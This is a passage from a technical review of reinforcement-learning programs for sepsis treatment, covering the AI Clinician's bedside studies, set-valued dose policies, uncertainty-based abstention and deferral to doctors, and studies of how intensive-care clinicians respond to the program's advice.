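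Festor and colleagues repeated in 2022 that the 2018 version of the AI Clinician was a proof of concept and was not meant to be used in that form. By then, the developers had begun working towards using the system at the bedside.

In a first study, XP1, researchers tested the software in "shadow mode". Off-duty doctors judged its recommendations on batches of patient data, so the advice could not affect anyone's care. Imperial College London's *Passive evaluation in operational environment of the AI Clinician decision support system* states that the main aim is to confirm that the software runs reliably in four intensive-care units.

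The next study, XP2, would run the program in real time beside patients in four London units, according to Syfrah (2023), a copy of the registry entry. It was planned to include 64 participants and last four months from February 2023. Doctors would record whether a suggested dose seemed right, whether it changed their prescription, and whether they would step in if a machine were about to give it automatically. Their answers could reveal hazards that no one had listed. But the study was observational and had no randomised comparison group, so it wasn't designed to show whether the program saves lives. The registry copy dates from the month the study was due to start and lists its status as unknown.

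According to its developers' publications, the AI Clinician is still a research system, and it has no reported approval for routine care. *From Protocols to Phenotypes*, a September 2026 review, finds that most AI models for intensive care are also still in development or validation.

Two of the original developers, Komorowski and Celi, have since become more cautious about what such programs should aim for. In *Improving sepsis care with Artificial Intelligence. What would Illich say?* (Komorowski, Rincon and colleagues, 2026), they and their co-authors argue that models should communicate uncertainty, avoid overconfident outputs and support doctors, patients and families in making decisions. They also argue that current models can't distinguish a patient with reversible sepsis from one for whom sepsis is part of dying. The four hazard definitions don't make this distinction either.

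## Policies that offer several acceptable treatments

A set-valued policy gives doctors several acceptable doses instead of one, which leaves more of the decision to them. Suppose three doses have estimated survival rates of 80, 78 and 60 per cent. Recommending only the first goes further than the data support, because the two-point difference between the first and second could easily be chance. It also leaves out what the doctor knows, for example that this patient has a weak heart and would tolerate the second dose better.

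Near-ties between treatments are likely in sepsis because many programs learn only from survival. Tang, Modi and colleagues (2020), in *Clinician-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, point out that two doses may keep patients alive equally often even though one has worse side effects. Park and colleagues found that recorded doses barely predicted how sick patients became, which also suggests that many doses are close to equal.

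### Keeping every dose close to the best

The idea of offering several acceptable treatments comes from Milani Fard and Pineau's *Non-Deterministic Policies in Markovian Decision Processes* (2011). They suggest offering a choice because the best treatments may really be almost equally good, or because there may be too little data to tell which is better. Their method deals only with the first case, and they left the second for later work.

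The method keeps every dose whose value lies within a set fraction of the best. If ζ is this margin and $V^*(s)$ is the value of state *s* under the best policy, the set is

$$\pi(s) = \{a : Q^{\pi}(s,a) \ge (1-\zeta)\,V^*(s)\}$$

If three doses have values of 0.80, 0.78 and 0.60 and the margin is 5 per cent, the cut-off is 0.95 × 0.80, or 0.76, so the policy offers the first two doses and excludes the third.

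That works for a single decision, but the value of a dose also depends on what doctors choose later. Suppose that after the 0.78 dose, the patient reaches a state where the best next dose has a value of 0.78 and another has 0.75. The cut-off there is about 0.74, so both are acceptable. If a doctor gives the 0.78 dose now and the 0.75 dose later, the resulting value is below the original cut-off of 0.76, even though each choice was acceptable when it was made.

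Over a whole stay, such losses multiply. If the program allowed a 5 per cent loss at each of 14 steps, the worst sequence of permitted doses would reduce an 80 per cent chance of survival to 0.95¹⁴ × 80, or 39 per cent. Milani Fard and Pineau therefore calculate values on the assumption that doctors always pick the worst dose in the set:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \min_{a \in \pi(s)} Q^{\pi}(s,a), \qquad Q^{\pi}(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V^{\pi}(s')$$

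Doctors wouldn't really choose that badly, but the limit then holds whatever they choose, provided that the estimated values are right.

The 5 per cent limit on loss now applies to the entire stay, which allows less than 0.4 per cent per step if spread evenly over 14 steps. Offering an alternative at one step can also rule out an alternative at another. In the example, the program can offer either the 0.78 dose now or the 0.75 dose later, but not both.

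The time needed to find the largest possible sets of acceptable treatments grows exponentially with the number of combinations of state and treatment. Milani Fard and Pineau tested their search on records from a depression trial, with 304 combinations. The search took 1.4 seconds with no margin and nearly two minutes with a margin of 2 per cent. The AI Clinician has 18,750 combinations.

The depression example also shows how sensitive the sets are to the margin. For the patients with the mildest symptoms at the second step of treatment, the program offered one treatment at a margin of 1 per cent, two at 1.5 per cent and four at 2 per cent. If 30 per cent of patients recover on a treatment, a 1 per cent margin is 0.3 percentage points. Estimating a recovery rate with a standard error that small would take about 23,000 patients on that treatment alone, and the trial had just over 4,000 in total.

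### Learning the sets from records

Tang and colleagues replaced the search with a variant of Q-learning, which works through patient histories one step at a time:

1. Ordinary Q-learning estimates $V^*(s)$ for every state.
2. The program takes one step from a recorded history: a state *s*, the dose *a*, the reward *r* and the next state *s′*.
3. It lists the doses in *s′* whose current estimated value reaches the cut-off, $(1-\zeta)V^*(s')$.
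4. It moves the value of dose *a* in state *s* a little towards a target based on the worst dose on that list.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 for many histories, then returns the doses that reach the cut-off in each state.

The target in step 4 is

$$\text{target} = r + \gamma \min_{a' \in \pi(s')} Q(s',a')$$

This method takes the minimum value over the acceptable doses, whereas ordinary Q-learning takes the maximum over all doses. If no dose reaches the cut-off, the program uses the maximum over all doses instead.

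A simpler "conservative" rule assumes that later choices will use up the whole margin. When the only reward comes at the end of the stay, as in most sepsis programs, this leaves no margin for earlier decisions, so the rule allows only doses exactly tied with the best. A looser rule assumes that later choices will be the best ones. On a grid-navigation task with margins below 4 per cent, Tang and colleagues found that the looser rule broke the promised limit and offered only slightly more choice than their own method.

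The algorithm provably settles on a single answer if patients never return to an earlier state and no reward is negative. Sepsis programs usually violate both conditions, because patients can re-enter a state and death scores −100. When states can repeat, the algorithm may keep alternating between accepting and rejecting a dose. Adding the dose to the acceptable set may allow a worst case in which the patient moves between two states indefinitely, which makes the dose unacceptable. Once the algorithm removes the dose, that loop is no longer possible and the dose looks acceptable again.

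In small artificial tasks with loops, the algorithm usually converged when the margin was small, but it became unstable when the discount factor was close to 1. The sepsis program uses a discount factor of 0.99. Tang and colleagues shrank the adjustments during training, and the values levelled off. Shrinking the adjustments would make almost any values level off, though, so this is weak evidence that the sets had converged on the right answer.

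### The sepsis experiment

Tang and colleagues used 20,940 patients from MIMIC-III, 70 per cent of them for training, and followed the AI Clinician's design with 750 states and 25 actions. On a critical-care doctor's advice, they changed the fluid levels to none, under 500 ml, 500 ml to 1 litre, 1 to 2 litres, and over 2 litres. This made 600 ml and 3 litres separate actions, whereas the AI Clinician treated them as the same one. They kept the rule that a policy can recommend a dose in a state only if doctors gave it there at least five times. They also kept the AI Clinician's data preparation, so the doses were probably paired with measurements from the same four hours, a mistake that Tang's group described in 2026.

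Tang and colleagues tried margins from 0 to 10 per cent and focused on 5 per cent, at which half of the states had more than one acceptable dose. They didn't report how often the doses that doctors gave were among the acceptable ones, so the experiment can't show how closely the acceptable doses resemble normal care.

They estimated the value of the policies with two versions of the doubly robust method:

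| Policy | Doubly robust | Weighted doubly robust |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors (observed) | 73.1 | 73.1 |
| Single best dose | 91.6 | 92.2 |
| Sets with a 5 per cent margin | 84.3 | 89.7 |

Offering sets of doses lowered the policy's estimated value by 8 per cent under one evaluation method and about 3 per cent under the other. The 8 per cent loss is more than a 5 per cent margin should allow, especially since the evaluation spread the choice over the doses in each set instead of always taking the worst. Tang and colleagues consider the result close enough, given the noise in the data and the difficulty of the task.

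The sets' apparent advantage over doctors is as doubtful as the AI Clinician's. The doctors' value of 73.1 fits the group's mortality of about 14 per cent if the evaluation didn't discount later rewards. On the same scale, a value of 92 means that only 4 per cent of patients would die. The paper gives an effective sample size of 2,801 out of 4,189, but this counts every patient whose records the evaluation could use, however little weight those records had. By the usual formula, the number could be far lower. Tang and colleagues acknowledge the limits of such evaluations and say they mainly aimed to find reasonable alternatives, not the best policy.

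Many of the alternatives were reasonable. The program most often recommended fluid alone, and the alternatives were usually neighbouring volumes. When it recommended a small amount of fluid with a vasopressor, the alternatives tended to be similar vasopressor doses.

Oddly, the program often treated very high doses of both drugs as equivalent to giving neither. Tang and colleagues suggest that some patients are so ill that their outcomes would be similar either way. This may be true, but the records include few severely ill patients who got no treatment. A list that contains both the highest dose and no dose would be little help to a doctor treating a patient in severe shock.

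### Why the sickest patients got less choice

The sets of acceptable treatments were larger on average for healthier patients than for sicker ones. Tang and colleagues think this is because the dose matters less when a patient is stable. That is plausible, but the margin they used to define acceptable treatments would produce the same pattern even if doses mattered equally for everyone.

The margin is a percentage of the state's value, so it allows a smaller loss where the value is low. Tang and colleagues chose this because a loss that a stable patient can tolerate could be devastating for a very sick one. However, the size of the effect depends on how the researchers score death. The table shows the largest loss of survival, in percentage points, that a 5 per cent margin allows, ignoring discounting.

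| Survival with the best dose | Death scores −100 | Death scores 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 2.25 | 4.75 |
| 80% | 1.5 | 4 |
| 60% | 0.5 | 3 |
| 50% | 0 | 2.5 |
| 40% | No dose qualifies | 2 |

Both ways of scoring lead to the same best dose, but for a patient with a 60 per cent chance of survival, one allows six times as much loss as the other. In the last row, the best dose has a value of −20 and the cut-off is 0.95 × −20, or −19, so even the best dose falls below the cut-off. Tang and colleagues fall back on ordinary Q-learning in such states. Stating the margin in percentage points of survival would avoid the problem and be easier for a doctor to interpret.

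### When there are few similar patients

The size of the set depends only on how close the estimated values are, not on how many patients they come from. A doctor might therefore read a set with one dose as a sign that the evidence clearly favours it, even when the estimates come from only five patients.

In the earlier example, 200 patients got treatment A, which had an estimated value of 20, and five got treatment B, which had an estimated value of 60. With a 5 per cent margin, the cut-off is 57, so the set contains only B. The doctor gets the same poorly supported recommendation that a single-dose program would give, and may trust it more because this program could have offered an alternative.

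Thin data can even make the sets smaller. Suppose two doses are equally good, and 20 per cent of patients die on either. A perfect program would offer both. With real records, chance separates the two estimates, and a 5 per cent margin keeps both doses only some of the time:

| Patients on each dose | Chance that the set contains both |
|---|---|
| 20 | 16% |
| 200 | 31% |
| 2,000 | 77% |

The minimum of five patients does little to prevent this, because the program needs far more than five to recognise a tie.

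### Adding uncertainty to the rule

A better rule for small samples compares ranges instead of single estimates. Fuentes-Vicente, Even and colleagues (2026), in *Set-Valued Policy Learning*, find the treatment with the highest lower bound and keep every treatment whose upper bound reaches it:

$$C(x) = \{a : u(x,a) \ge \max_{a'} \ell(x,a')\}$$

$\ell$ and *u* are the lower and upper ends of the interval for treatment *a* in a patient with measurements *x*. In the example, the interval for A runs from 6 to 34 and the interval for B from −43 to 99. The highest lower bound is 6, and both upper bounds exceed it, so the policy offers the doctor both treatments. If the intervals are valid and there is no unobserved confounder, the set of offered treatments contains a best treatment with a chosen probability, such as 90 per cent.

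However, the sets can become too large to be useful. In the earlier state with five common doses and twenty rare ones, the set would exclude a rare dose only if all five patients who received it had died, so the doctor would usually get a list of nearly all 25 doses.

The size of the sets also depends on how the program calculates the intervals. Fuentes-Vicente and colleagues simulated 10,000 training patients with four treatments, of which one or two were best. The average set had 1.6 treatments when the intervals came from a linear model and 2.6 when they came from a random forest, which combines many decision trees. Both methods nearly always included a best treatment, so the extra treatments in the larger sets were mostly not best.

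The same paper offers a second method, conformal prediction, which needs no intervals. It measures how far each treatment's predicted outcome falls short of the best alternative, then sets a cut-off using patients left out of training. Setting the cut-off normally requires each patient's correct answer, but nobody knows which treatment would have been best for a past patient, so another program has to estimate it. The researchers replace some of these estimates with random treatments, which widens the sets of acceptable treatments and makes them less dependent on the estimates. Enough randomness guarantees that the sets include a best treatment at the chosen rate, but the amount needed depends on quantities that nobody can observe.

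Fuentes-Vicente and colleagues applied their methods to fertility treatment and to transfusions after major injuries. In the transfusion data, the interval-based method couldn't determine whether to transfuse 15 per cent of the 6,679 test patients. All the policies they compared had estimated values close to that of the doctors' decisions. Both applications involve a single decision, so the methods didn't have to allow for poor choices at later steps, as a sepsis program would.

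*Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis* (2021) estimates uncertainty by bootstrapping and offers every dose whose value isn't significantly different from that of the recommended dose. The list is therefore longer when the recommendation is uncertain. Treatment B had one death among five patients, so its resampled values would range from about −20 to 100, and treatment A would stay on the list.

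But as in off-policy evaluation, resampling can make a value look far too certain when every patient used to estimate it survived. This could easily happen in the state from Ji and colleagues' replication where the recommended dose had been given six times, since nearly all patients in that state recovered. An exact interval like those used for A and B above avoids this problem. Even if all six patients survived, it would include mortality rates of up to 46 per cent.

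*Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* (2021) recommends one dose instead of offering several. When two doses have very close values, its method can pick the one with less uncertainty or the one doctors would be more likely to give. The user decides how much each consideration counts. This should lead to fewer strange recommendations, but the doctor doesn't learn that the two doses were nearly tied.

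### Estimating what a set is worth

The value of a policy that offers several treatments depends on how doctors choose among them. Suppose it offers two doses, with survival rates of 80 and 60 per cent. Survival is 60 per cent if doctors always choose the worse dose and 70 per cent if they choose at random. If they have given the better dose three times as often as the other in the past, and continue to do so, survival is 75 per cent.

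Fuentes-Vicente and colleagues recommend reporting two figures, one that assumes doctors choose at random from the set and one that assumes they choose according to past habits. The random figure drops when a set contains bad options, and it is a safe lower limit as long as doctors choose better than chance. The habit-based figure is more realistic if doctors keep their habits, but a list of options may change them. Whether people choose well from a set needs separate testing. Milani Fard and Pineau tested this with a Wikipedia search game, and *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (2025) tests it for longer series of decisions.

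### Sets for a patient unlike the others

Rules based on uncertainty help when a dose is rare in a well-recorded state. They may not help the 28-year-old woman with a failing liver if the program groups her with hundreds of ordinary patients. The intervals are then narrow and the policy offers only a few doses, even if none of them suits her.

Using a filter like Sun and Tang's to remove poorly supported doses before forming the set wouldn't solve this, because the filter relies on the same supposedly similar patients.

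*The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* argues that uncertainty should change what a program does, including which treatments it offers. Set-valued policies only partly do this. Milani Fard and Pineau, like Tang and colleagues, require every set to contain at least one treatment, so their programs would recommend a treatment for the woman even if no past patient resembled her.

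## Abstaining and deferring to the clinician

If no past patient resembles the 28-year-old woman with a failing liver, the safest program may be one that can abstain, or give no recommendation. A program can also defer, handing the decision to the doctor under an explicit rule. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025) traces the idea of abstaining to a rule that Chow described in 1970 for programs that sort cases into classes. Under this rule, a program should abstain when its chance of error exceeds the penalty for abstaining, measured as a fraction of the penalty for an error. If the penalty for abstaining is a fifth of the penalty for an error, the program should abstain when its chance of error is above 20 per cent.

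A dosing program can't apply this rule directly, because nobody knows which dose would have been best for a past patient. It has to rely on indirect warning signs.

### Three warning signs

A program can count how many similar patients received the dose it is about to recommend. If *x* is the new patient's list of measurements and *r* is the largest distance that still counts as similar, the count for dose *a* is

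$$N_r(x,a) = \sum_i \mathbf{1}\big[\lVert x_i - x\rVert \le r \ \text{and}\ a_i = a\big]$$

This searches around the patient herself, not within the state that the program assigned her to.

Another warning sign is disagreement between models. Developers train *B* models, each on a different random resample of the patients, and calculate the share that would not choose the recommended dose $a^*$:

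$$D(x) = 1 - \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} \mathbf{1}\big[\arg\max_a Q_b(x,a) = a^*\big]$$

The program can also check how far the best dose is ahead of the second best:

$$\Delta(x) = Q(x,a^*) - \max_{a \ne a^*} Q(x,a)$$

These signs can conflict for the same patient. Suppose the woman's state contains 300 patients who got the recommended dose, of whom 20 per cent died, and 250 who got the next-best dose, of whom 30 per cent died. None of the 550 had liver failure. The table compares her with an ordinary patient who has 2,000 close matches in the records for each of two doses, with mortalities of 20 and 20.5 per cent.

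| | Woman with liver failure | Ordinary patient |
|---|---|---|
| Similar patients who got the recommended dose | 0 | 2,000 |
| Resampled models that would choose another dose | Under 1% | About 35% |
| Gap between the two best doses | 20 points | 1 point |

Only the count gives a warning about the woman. The models agree because they all learned from the same ordinary patients. For the ordinary patient, disagreement between the models and the small gap both give a warning, but the choice matters little because the two doses are almost equally good. Offering both doses would be more useful than abstaining. When only two treatments are available, however, offering both amounts to deferring to the clinician, as Fuentes-Vicente and colleagues point out.

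The count depends on the choice of *r*. If patients in the woman's state vary independently on 48 measurements, as in the earlier distance example, two typical patients are about 5.9 apart, and she is about 7.7 from a typical patient. With *r* at 6, she has almost no similar patients. With *r* at 8, most patients in the state count as similar and the warning disappears.

A strict minimum on how often doctors must have chosen an action also leaves many patients without a recommendation. According to Komorowski and colleagues' figures, the AI Clinician would have to abstain in 32 per cent of its states if it required more than 5 per cent of doctors to have chosen its recommended action.

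### What resampling can detect

*Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis*, by Ran Liu and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University, bases its warnings on resampling. They used 21,189 intensive-care stays from MIMIC-III, with 200 states and 30 actions, and learned the value of every action from 100 resampled sets of patients. The program recommends the action with the highest value and sorts the others into three groups. It rejects actions with significantly lower values, accepts the rest, and separately marks those that no doctor chose in that state. Doctors would see the three groups as coloured dose ranges on a timeline of the patient's stay.

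The program rejected 69.9 per cent of the actions that doctors had taken, with a stated confidence of 99 per cent. That confidence is misleading because the researchers used a rank-sum test, which checks whether one set of numbers tends to be higher than another, and apparently applied it to the 100 resampled values of each action. The result therefore depends on the number of resamples as well as the number of patients. If the correction for multiple tests covers the 29 alternatives in a state, the test rejects an action once the recommended one has the higher value in about 64 per cent of comparisons. With 10,000 resamples, just over 51 per cent would be enough.

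In the earlier example, with 200 patients on treatment A and five on treatment B, B would have the higher value in about 84 per cent of comparisons. The test would reject A even though the ranges of the two treatments overlap. The doctor would see a warning against A, the well-documented treatment, but none about B, because the program marks only actions that nobody in that state received.

Resampling also does not capture other sources of instability. All 100 models used the same states and the same reward, so comparing them could not show how much the choice of reward mattered. When Ran Liu and colleagues trained a second set of 100 models with an added reward for lowering the patient's predicted risk of death, the share of rejected actions fell to 64.0 per cent and the average recommended fluid dose fell from 485 to 419 ml per four hours.

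Their most important finding was a bias against aggressive treatment. When one state combines patients in septic shock with healthier patients, who get less treatment and survive more often, the program learns to recommend less treatment for everyone in the state. This resembles confounding by a hidden factor, except that the database recorded the difference in severity and the clustering discarded it. In their evaluation, a policy of no vasopressors and the lowest fluid level scored about as well as the doctors' policy.

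To reduce the bias, the researchers gave more weight to measurements that correlate with treatment, severity and death, then clustered the patients on the weighted measurements. This separated patients in shock from the others more clearly and made doses within each state more alike. The program then recommended the highest fluid level for patients in shock more often than doctors gave it, but still recommended the highest vasopressor doses less often than doctors did. The researchers didn't compare recommendations with and without the weighting, so the size of the improvement is unknown. Also, if doctors treat nearly everyone in a state alike, there are few patients from whom to learn how another dose would have worked.

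### Too little data or an unpredictable illness

A value can be uncertain because the program has seen too few patients (epistemic uncertainty) or because similar patients have very different outcomes (aleatoric uncertainty). More records reduce only epistemic uncertainty.

Festor, Luise and colleagues (2021), in *Enabling risk-aware Reinforcement Learning for medical interventions through uncertainty decomposition*, separated the two in a sepsis program adapted from the AI Clinician. Their network predicts a range of possible returns for each dose, divided into *N* quantiles $y_1$ to $y_N$, and considers many plausible settings θ of its own weights:

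$$\sigma^2_{\text{epistemic}} = \mathbb{E}_i\big[\mathrm{Var}_\theta(y_i)\big], \qquad \sigma^2_{\text{aleatoric}} = \mathrm{Var}_i\big[\mathbb{E}_\theta(y_i)\big]$$

The first formula measures how much the settings disagree about each quantile. The second averages their predictions and measures how widely the returns are spread. In an invented example with two settings and three quantiles, both doses have a value of 20:

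| | Setting 1 | Setting 2 | Epistemic standard deviation | Aleatoric standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dose 1 | −60, 20, 100 | −60, 20, 100 | 0 | 65 |
| Dose 2 | 50, 60, 70 | −30, −20, −10 | 40 | 8 |

A program should be more reluctant to recommend dose 2 than dose 1, because the spread for dose 1 may only mean that the patient is very ill. If the outcome is scored only by survival, aleatoric uncertainty is highest for patients who have a 50% chance of dying whichever dose they get.

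Festor and colleagues first tested the method on a grid-navigation task, where they removed nearly all the data about the central square. The program correctly showed high epistemic uncertainty there. In the sepsis model, with 752 states and 25 actions, high epistemic uncertainty appeared only in less-visited states. This is encouraging, but for safety, rarely visited states must also reliably have high uncertainty. It's also unclear what they counted as a visit, because the text describes visits in the patient records, while a figure caption describes simulated histories under the learned policy. They present the work as a proof of concept.

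The number of models also matters, because two models can agree by chance. *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay* (2025) notes that an earlier use of this decomposition compared only two.

Nanayakkara and colleagues used 25, each trained on a smaller resample of MIMIC-III patients, in *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control*, which a journal published in 2022. Their program chooses among nine actions every hour by a score:

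$$\text{score}(s,a) = \beta\,\mathrm{softmax}\big(Q(s,a)\big) + (1-\beta)\,G(s,a) - \lambda\,u(s,a)$$

Softmax turns the values into positive numbers that add up to 1, *G* is the estimated probability that doctors would choose the action, and *u* measures how much the 25 models disagree about that action's possible returns. The user sets β and λ. If an unfamiliar patient raises *u* by the same amount for every action, the ranking stays the same, so the program still recommends an action.

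The researchers illustrate the method with two patients. For the one who died, the gaps between actions and the models' uncertainty both grew as the patient deteriorated. For the one who survived, both were small after recovery. A program that abstained when the gap was small would advise on the dying patient, where its estimates were least reliable, but not on the recovering one. A program that abstained when uncertainty was high would instead advise only on the recovering patient.

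The gap also depends on the length of a time step. Nanayakkara and colleagues explain that an error in treating a stable patient does little harm in their model because the program can correct it an hour later. With four-hour steps, the same error would last longer, so any threshold for the gap would need to change.

*Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification in Mechanical Ventilation Treatment* (Eghbali, Alhanai and Ghassemi, 2024) added conformal prediction to a double deep Q-network that chooses ventilator settings, to counter actions outside the records and overestimated values. Conformal guarantees usually hold on average across patients, so a method that is right 90 per cent of the time could still be wrong for every patient in a rare group.

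### Deferring now or at the next step

*A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) states that, for a single prediction, asking an expert is worthwhile when the expected reduction in error is larger than the fee. In sepsis treatment, a decision also affects which choices remain later.

Suppose a program would give a patient more fluid at noon, while the doctor would give norepinephrine. If the doctor decides at noon, 80 per cent of such patients survive. If the program decides, half of them have fluid in their lungs by four o'clock. The doctor then takes over, and 60 per cent of those patients and 85 per cent of the rest survive, an average of 72.5 per cent. A rule based only on immediate results would not defer at noon, because nothing has gone wrong yet, and deferring at four o'clock can't undo the damage.

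Joshi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2021), in *Learning-to-defer for sequential medical decision-making under uncertainty*, compare deferring now with deferring one step later. The treatment policy itself is fixed, and their method learns only when to hand over. It defers in state *s* at time *t* if

$$P\big(V_{\text{program now}}(s) < V_{\text{doctor now}}(s) - c\big) > \tau$$

Both values assume that the program and the doctor share later decisions under the same deferral rule. The cost *c* is how much better the doctor has to be, and τ is how likely that has to be. In the noon example, the program defers if *c* is below 7.5 percentage points of survival, assuming the figures are certain. The method learns the rule as follows:

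1. It uses the records to estimate which transitions between states are plausible at each time step.
2. It draws many possible models of patients from those estimates.
3. It starts at the last time step, where there are no later decisions to consider, and calculates both values in every model.
4. It defers in a state if the share of models that favour the doctor exceeds τ.
5. It moves back one step and repeats the calculation, using the deferral decisions it has already worked out for later steps.

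The researchers tested this on an artificial task, a diabetes simulator and records of HIV treatment, but not on sepsis. The values below leave out the penalty for deferring, and each row has its own scale.

| Test | Program alone | Expert alone | Program with deferral | Decisions deferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial task | −1.8 | 5.5 | 8.0 | 51% |
| Diabetes simulator | 13.2 | 34.2 | 36.9 | 40% |
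| HIV, switch to second-line drugs | 5.8 | 14.1 | 14.8 | 34% |
| HIV, different viral subtype | 3.3 | 5.6 | 8.8 | 46% |

The combination did better than the program or the expert alone, though only slightly in the first HIV test. Accounting for uncertainty about the model made a large difference with real records. When the method used a single model of patients instead of many, its value in the two HIV tests fell to 9.3 and 6.5.

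These tests favour deferral because the programs were weak. The artificial program was designed to choose badly, and the diabetes program had learned on a different virtual patient. The "expert" was another learned policy in the diabetes test and a course of drugs from guidelines or clinical advisers in the HIV tests, rather than a doctor making decisions. The HIV values are estimates from past records.

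Under this rule, the program doesn't always defer when data are thin. Suppose again that there are two treatments, A and B, and that the doctor would give A and the program would give B. Starting with no assumption about B's mortality, the chance that A is better is about 23 per cent, so the program gives B if τ is 0.5 and defers if τ is 0.2. But if *c* is five percentage points of mortality, it gives B even when τ is 0.2, because the chance that A is better by at least that much is only 16 per cent.

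Joshi and colleagues suggest a smaller deferral penalty, *c*, in critical care than in chronic disease. They treat *c* as constant, but *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026), which concerns language-model systems, notes that the penalty depends on the situation because expert capacity is limited. A doctor with one stable patient can take over more easily than one with three in shock. If a sepsis program only gives advice, the doctor makes every decision anyway, so abstaining takes up little extra time but loses any benefit the advice would have had.

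### Judging a program by the cases it keeps

Researchers usually judge abstention by ranking cases by uncertainty, letting the program handle only the most certain ones, and plotting its performance against the share it handles. This plot can mislead for treatment policies because the most certain cases are often the healthiest patients.

In a hypothetical group of patients, 60 per cent are common cases, with a mortality of 10 per cent when doctors choose the treatment and 8 per cent when the program does. Another 30 per cent have a mortality of 20 per cent either way. The remaining 10 per cent are rare cases, with a mortality of 40 per cent under doctors and 60 per cent under the program. The program defers the rare cases to doctors first and the common cases last.

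| Share kept by the program | Mortality among kept patients | Doctors' mortality for the same patients | Mortality of the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 16.8% | 16.0% | 16.8% |
| 90% | 12.0% | 13.3% | 14.8% |
| 60% | 8.0% | 10.0% | 14.8% |
| 30% | 8.0% | 10.0% | 15.4% |
| 0% | | | 16.0% |

With deferral, the whole group's mortality is at most 1.2 points lower than doctors achieve alone, and half of that benefit is gone when the program keeps only 30 per cent of patients. The second column makes deferral look much more effective, because mortality there falls by more than half. A fair plot therefore shows the result for all patients, as Joshi and colleagues do by plotting total value against the frequency of deferral. It should also include a program that defers at random. In this example, random deferral would never beat the doctors, so the benefit comes entirely from deferring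 the right patients.

Frequent deferral makes a policy easier to evaluate. At a deferred step, the policy is the same as the doctors', so that step doesn't change a patient's weight in off-policy evaluation. If a policy decides all 14 steps and agrees with doctors half the time, almost none of the AI Clinician's 3,417 test patients would match it throughout. If it decides only three steps and defers the rest, about 427 would match. With more matches, the estimate is more reliable, but the policy being evaluated makes fewer decisions.

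### When all the models agree on the wrong dose

None of the three warning signs detects an unobserved confounder. In the earlier example of the unrecorded danger sign, a helpful treatment appeared to triple mortality. With 50 patients on each option, fewer than one in a thousand resampled models would choose the treatment, so the program would recommend withholding it with high confidence.

Ran Liu and colleagues acknowledge that resampling can't detect bias in the data. Nanayakkara and colleagues' vasopressor results may be an example. Their program recommended vasopressors more often as patients approached death, while doctors gave them about 40 per cent of the time and much less in the last ten hours. The pattern was similar when the program recommended a vasopressor only if a set share of the models agreed. But the data didn't record when families had decided to stop extraordinary treatment,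 so agreement among the models is weak evidence that doctors gave too little.

A program can allow for hidden factors. *From Observational Data to Clinical Recommendations* (2025) describes a method that combines the uncertainty from small samples with an assumed limit on confounding by these factors, and defers to the clinician if the interval for the treatment's effect includes zero. In the danger-sign example, the program would still recommend withholding treatment if hidden factors were assumed to at most double the odds of treatment, but would defer if the limit were fivefold. The paper also notes that developers may accept more uncertainty than usual to avoid deferring too often, which in this example would bring back the wrong recommendation to withhold treatment.

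*Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement with Human-AI Teams* (2023) also builds a limit on confounding into a program that learns when to defer. The approach assumes that human experts know about the hidden factors. This assumption is often reasonable at the bedside, where a doctor can see mottled skin or learn what the family wants, but it fails for factors the doctor doesn't know about, such as an undiagnosed heart condition.

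### Patients who are hard for everyone

Deferring to the doctor helps a rare patient only if the doctor is likely to choose better than the program. The 28-year-old woman's doctor may never have treated sepsis in someone with both liver failure and an inherited blood disorder. The records contain too little evidence about such patients to show whether the doctor or the program would do better, and none of the experiments described here measured how well doctors treat them.

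Unlike the program, the doctor can examine the patient, call a liver specialist, or start with a small dose and change it within minutes. Joshi and colleagues suggest that when epistemic uncertainty is high in a rare case, the clinician might depart from usual practice and consult several experts. To do that, she needs to know why the program deferred. If she learns that no similar patient had liver failure, she will know which specialist to call, but a general warning of low confidence could also mean that two ordinary doses were nearly tied.

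## How intensive-care doctors respond to the recommendations

Deferral rules, sets of acceptable doses and lists of hazards all leave decisions to a doctor, who has to notice when the program's advice is wrong. Since 2023, research groups in London and Pittsburgh have tested how intensive-care doctors handle such advice. They used written cases and a simulated ward, so the doctors' answers did not affect any real patient's treatment.

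### How far advice moves a dose

Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, asked 86 doctors to prescribe fluid and a vasopressor for patients from MIMIC-III. Each doctor worked through 16 cases, the first four for practice. In some cases doctors saw only the patient's data, while in others they also saw the doses that other doctors had given similar patients, the AI Clinician's recommendation, or the recommendation with an explanation. Different doctors saw different information about the same patient, so the researchers could compare their doses.

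The recommendation alone shifted the fluid dose by an average of 90 ml an hour and the vasopressor dose by 0.05 µg per kg per minute. With an explanation, the shifts were 85 ml and 0.05 µg, so explaining the advice made no measurable difference. Seeing other doctors' doses had a smaller effect, which could have been chance. The doctors' experience and attitudes to AI mattered little. These figures measure the size of the changes, whether up or down, and nobody knows the best dose for these patients, so the experiment can't show whether the advice improved the doctors' prescriptions.

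The explanation listed the five measurements on which the patient was closest to the average for their state. This is misleading for unusual patients. The 28-year-old woman's bilirubin would rank last, and the explanation would show only ways in which she is typical. Several doctors commented that the listed measurements made no physiological sense. Doctors who rated the explanations as more useful didn't follow the explained recommendations more closely.

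### Ignoring, trusting and negotiating

In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) listened to 24 clinicians think aloud while treating four patients on screen. The researchers had retrained the AI Clinician on MIMIC-IV and chose patients for whom it disagreed with common practice. Participants decided the first case without advice. For the next three, they got, in turn, a written recommendation, a recommendation with a chart of the measurements that had determined the patient's state, and a recommendation with a chart comparing five treatments.

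Seven participants ignored the advice in every case. Two accepted at least part of it every time, and three either followed it completely or dismissed it, depending on how sure they were of their own plan. The largest group, twelve participants, negotiated, for example by giving the recommended fluid but not the vasopressor, or by agreeing with the vasopressor but wanting to wait a couple of hours to see whether fluid worked. Seniority didn't explain the differences. Both participants who always accepted something were attending physicians, the most senior group, but so were five of the seven who ignored the advice.

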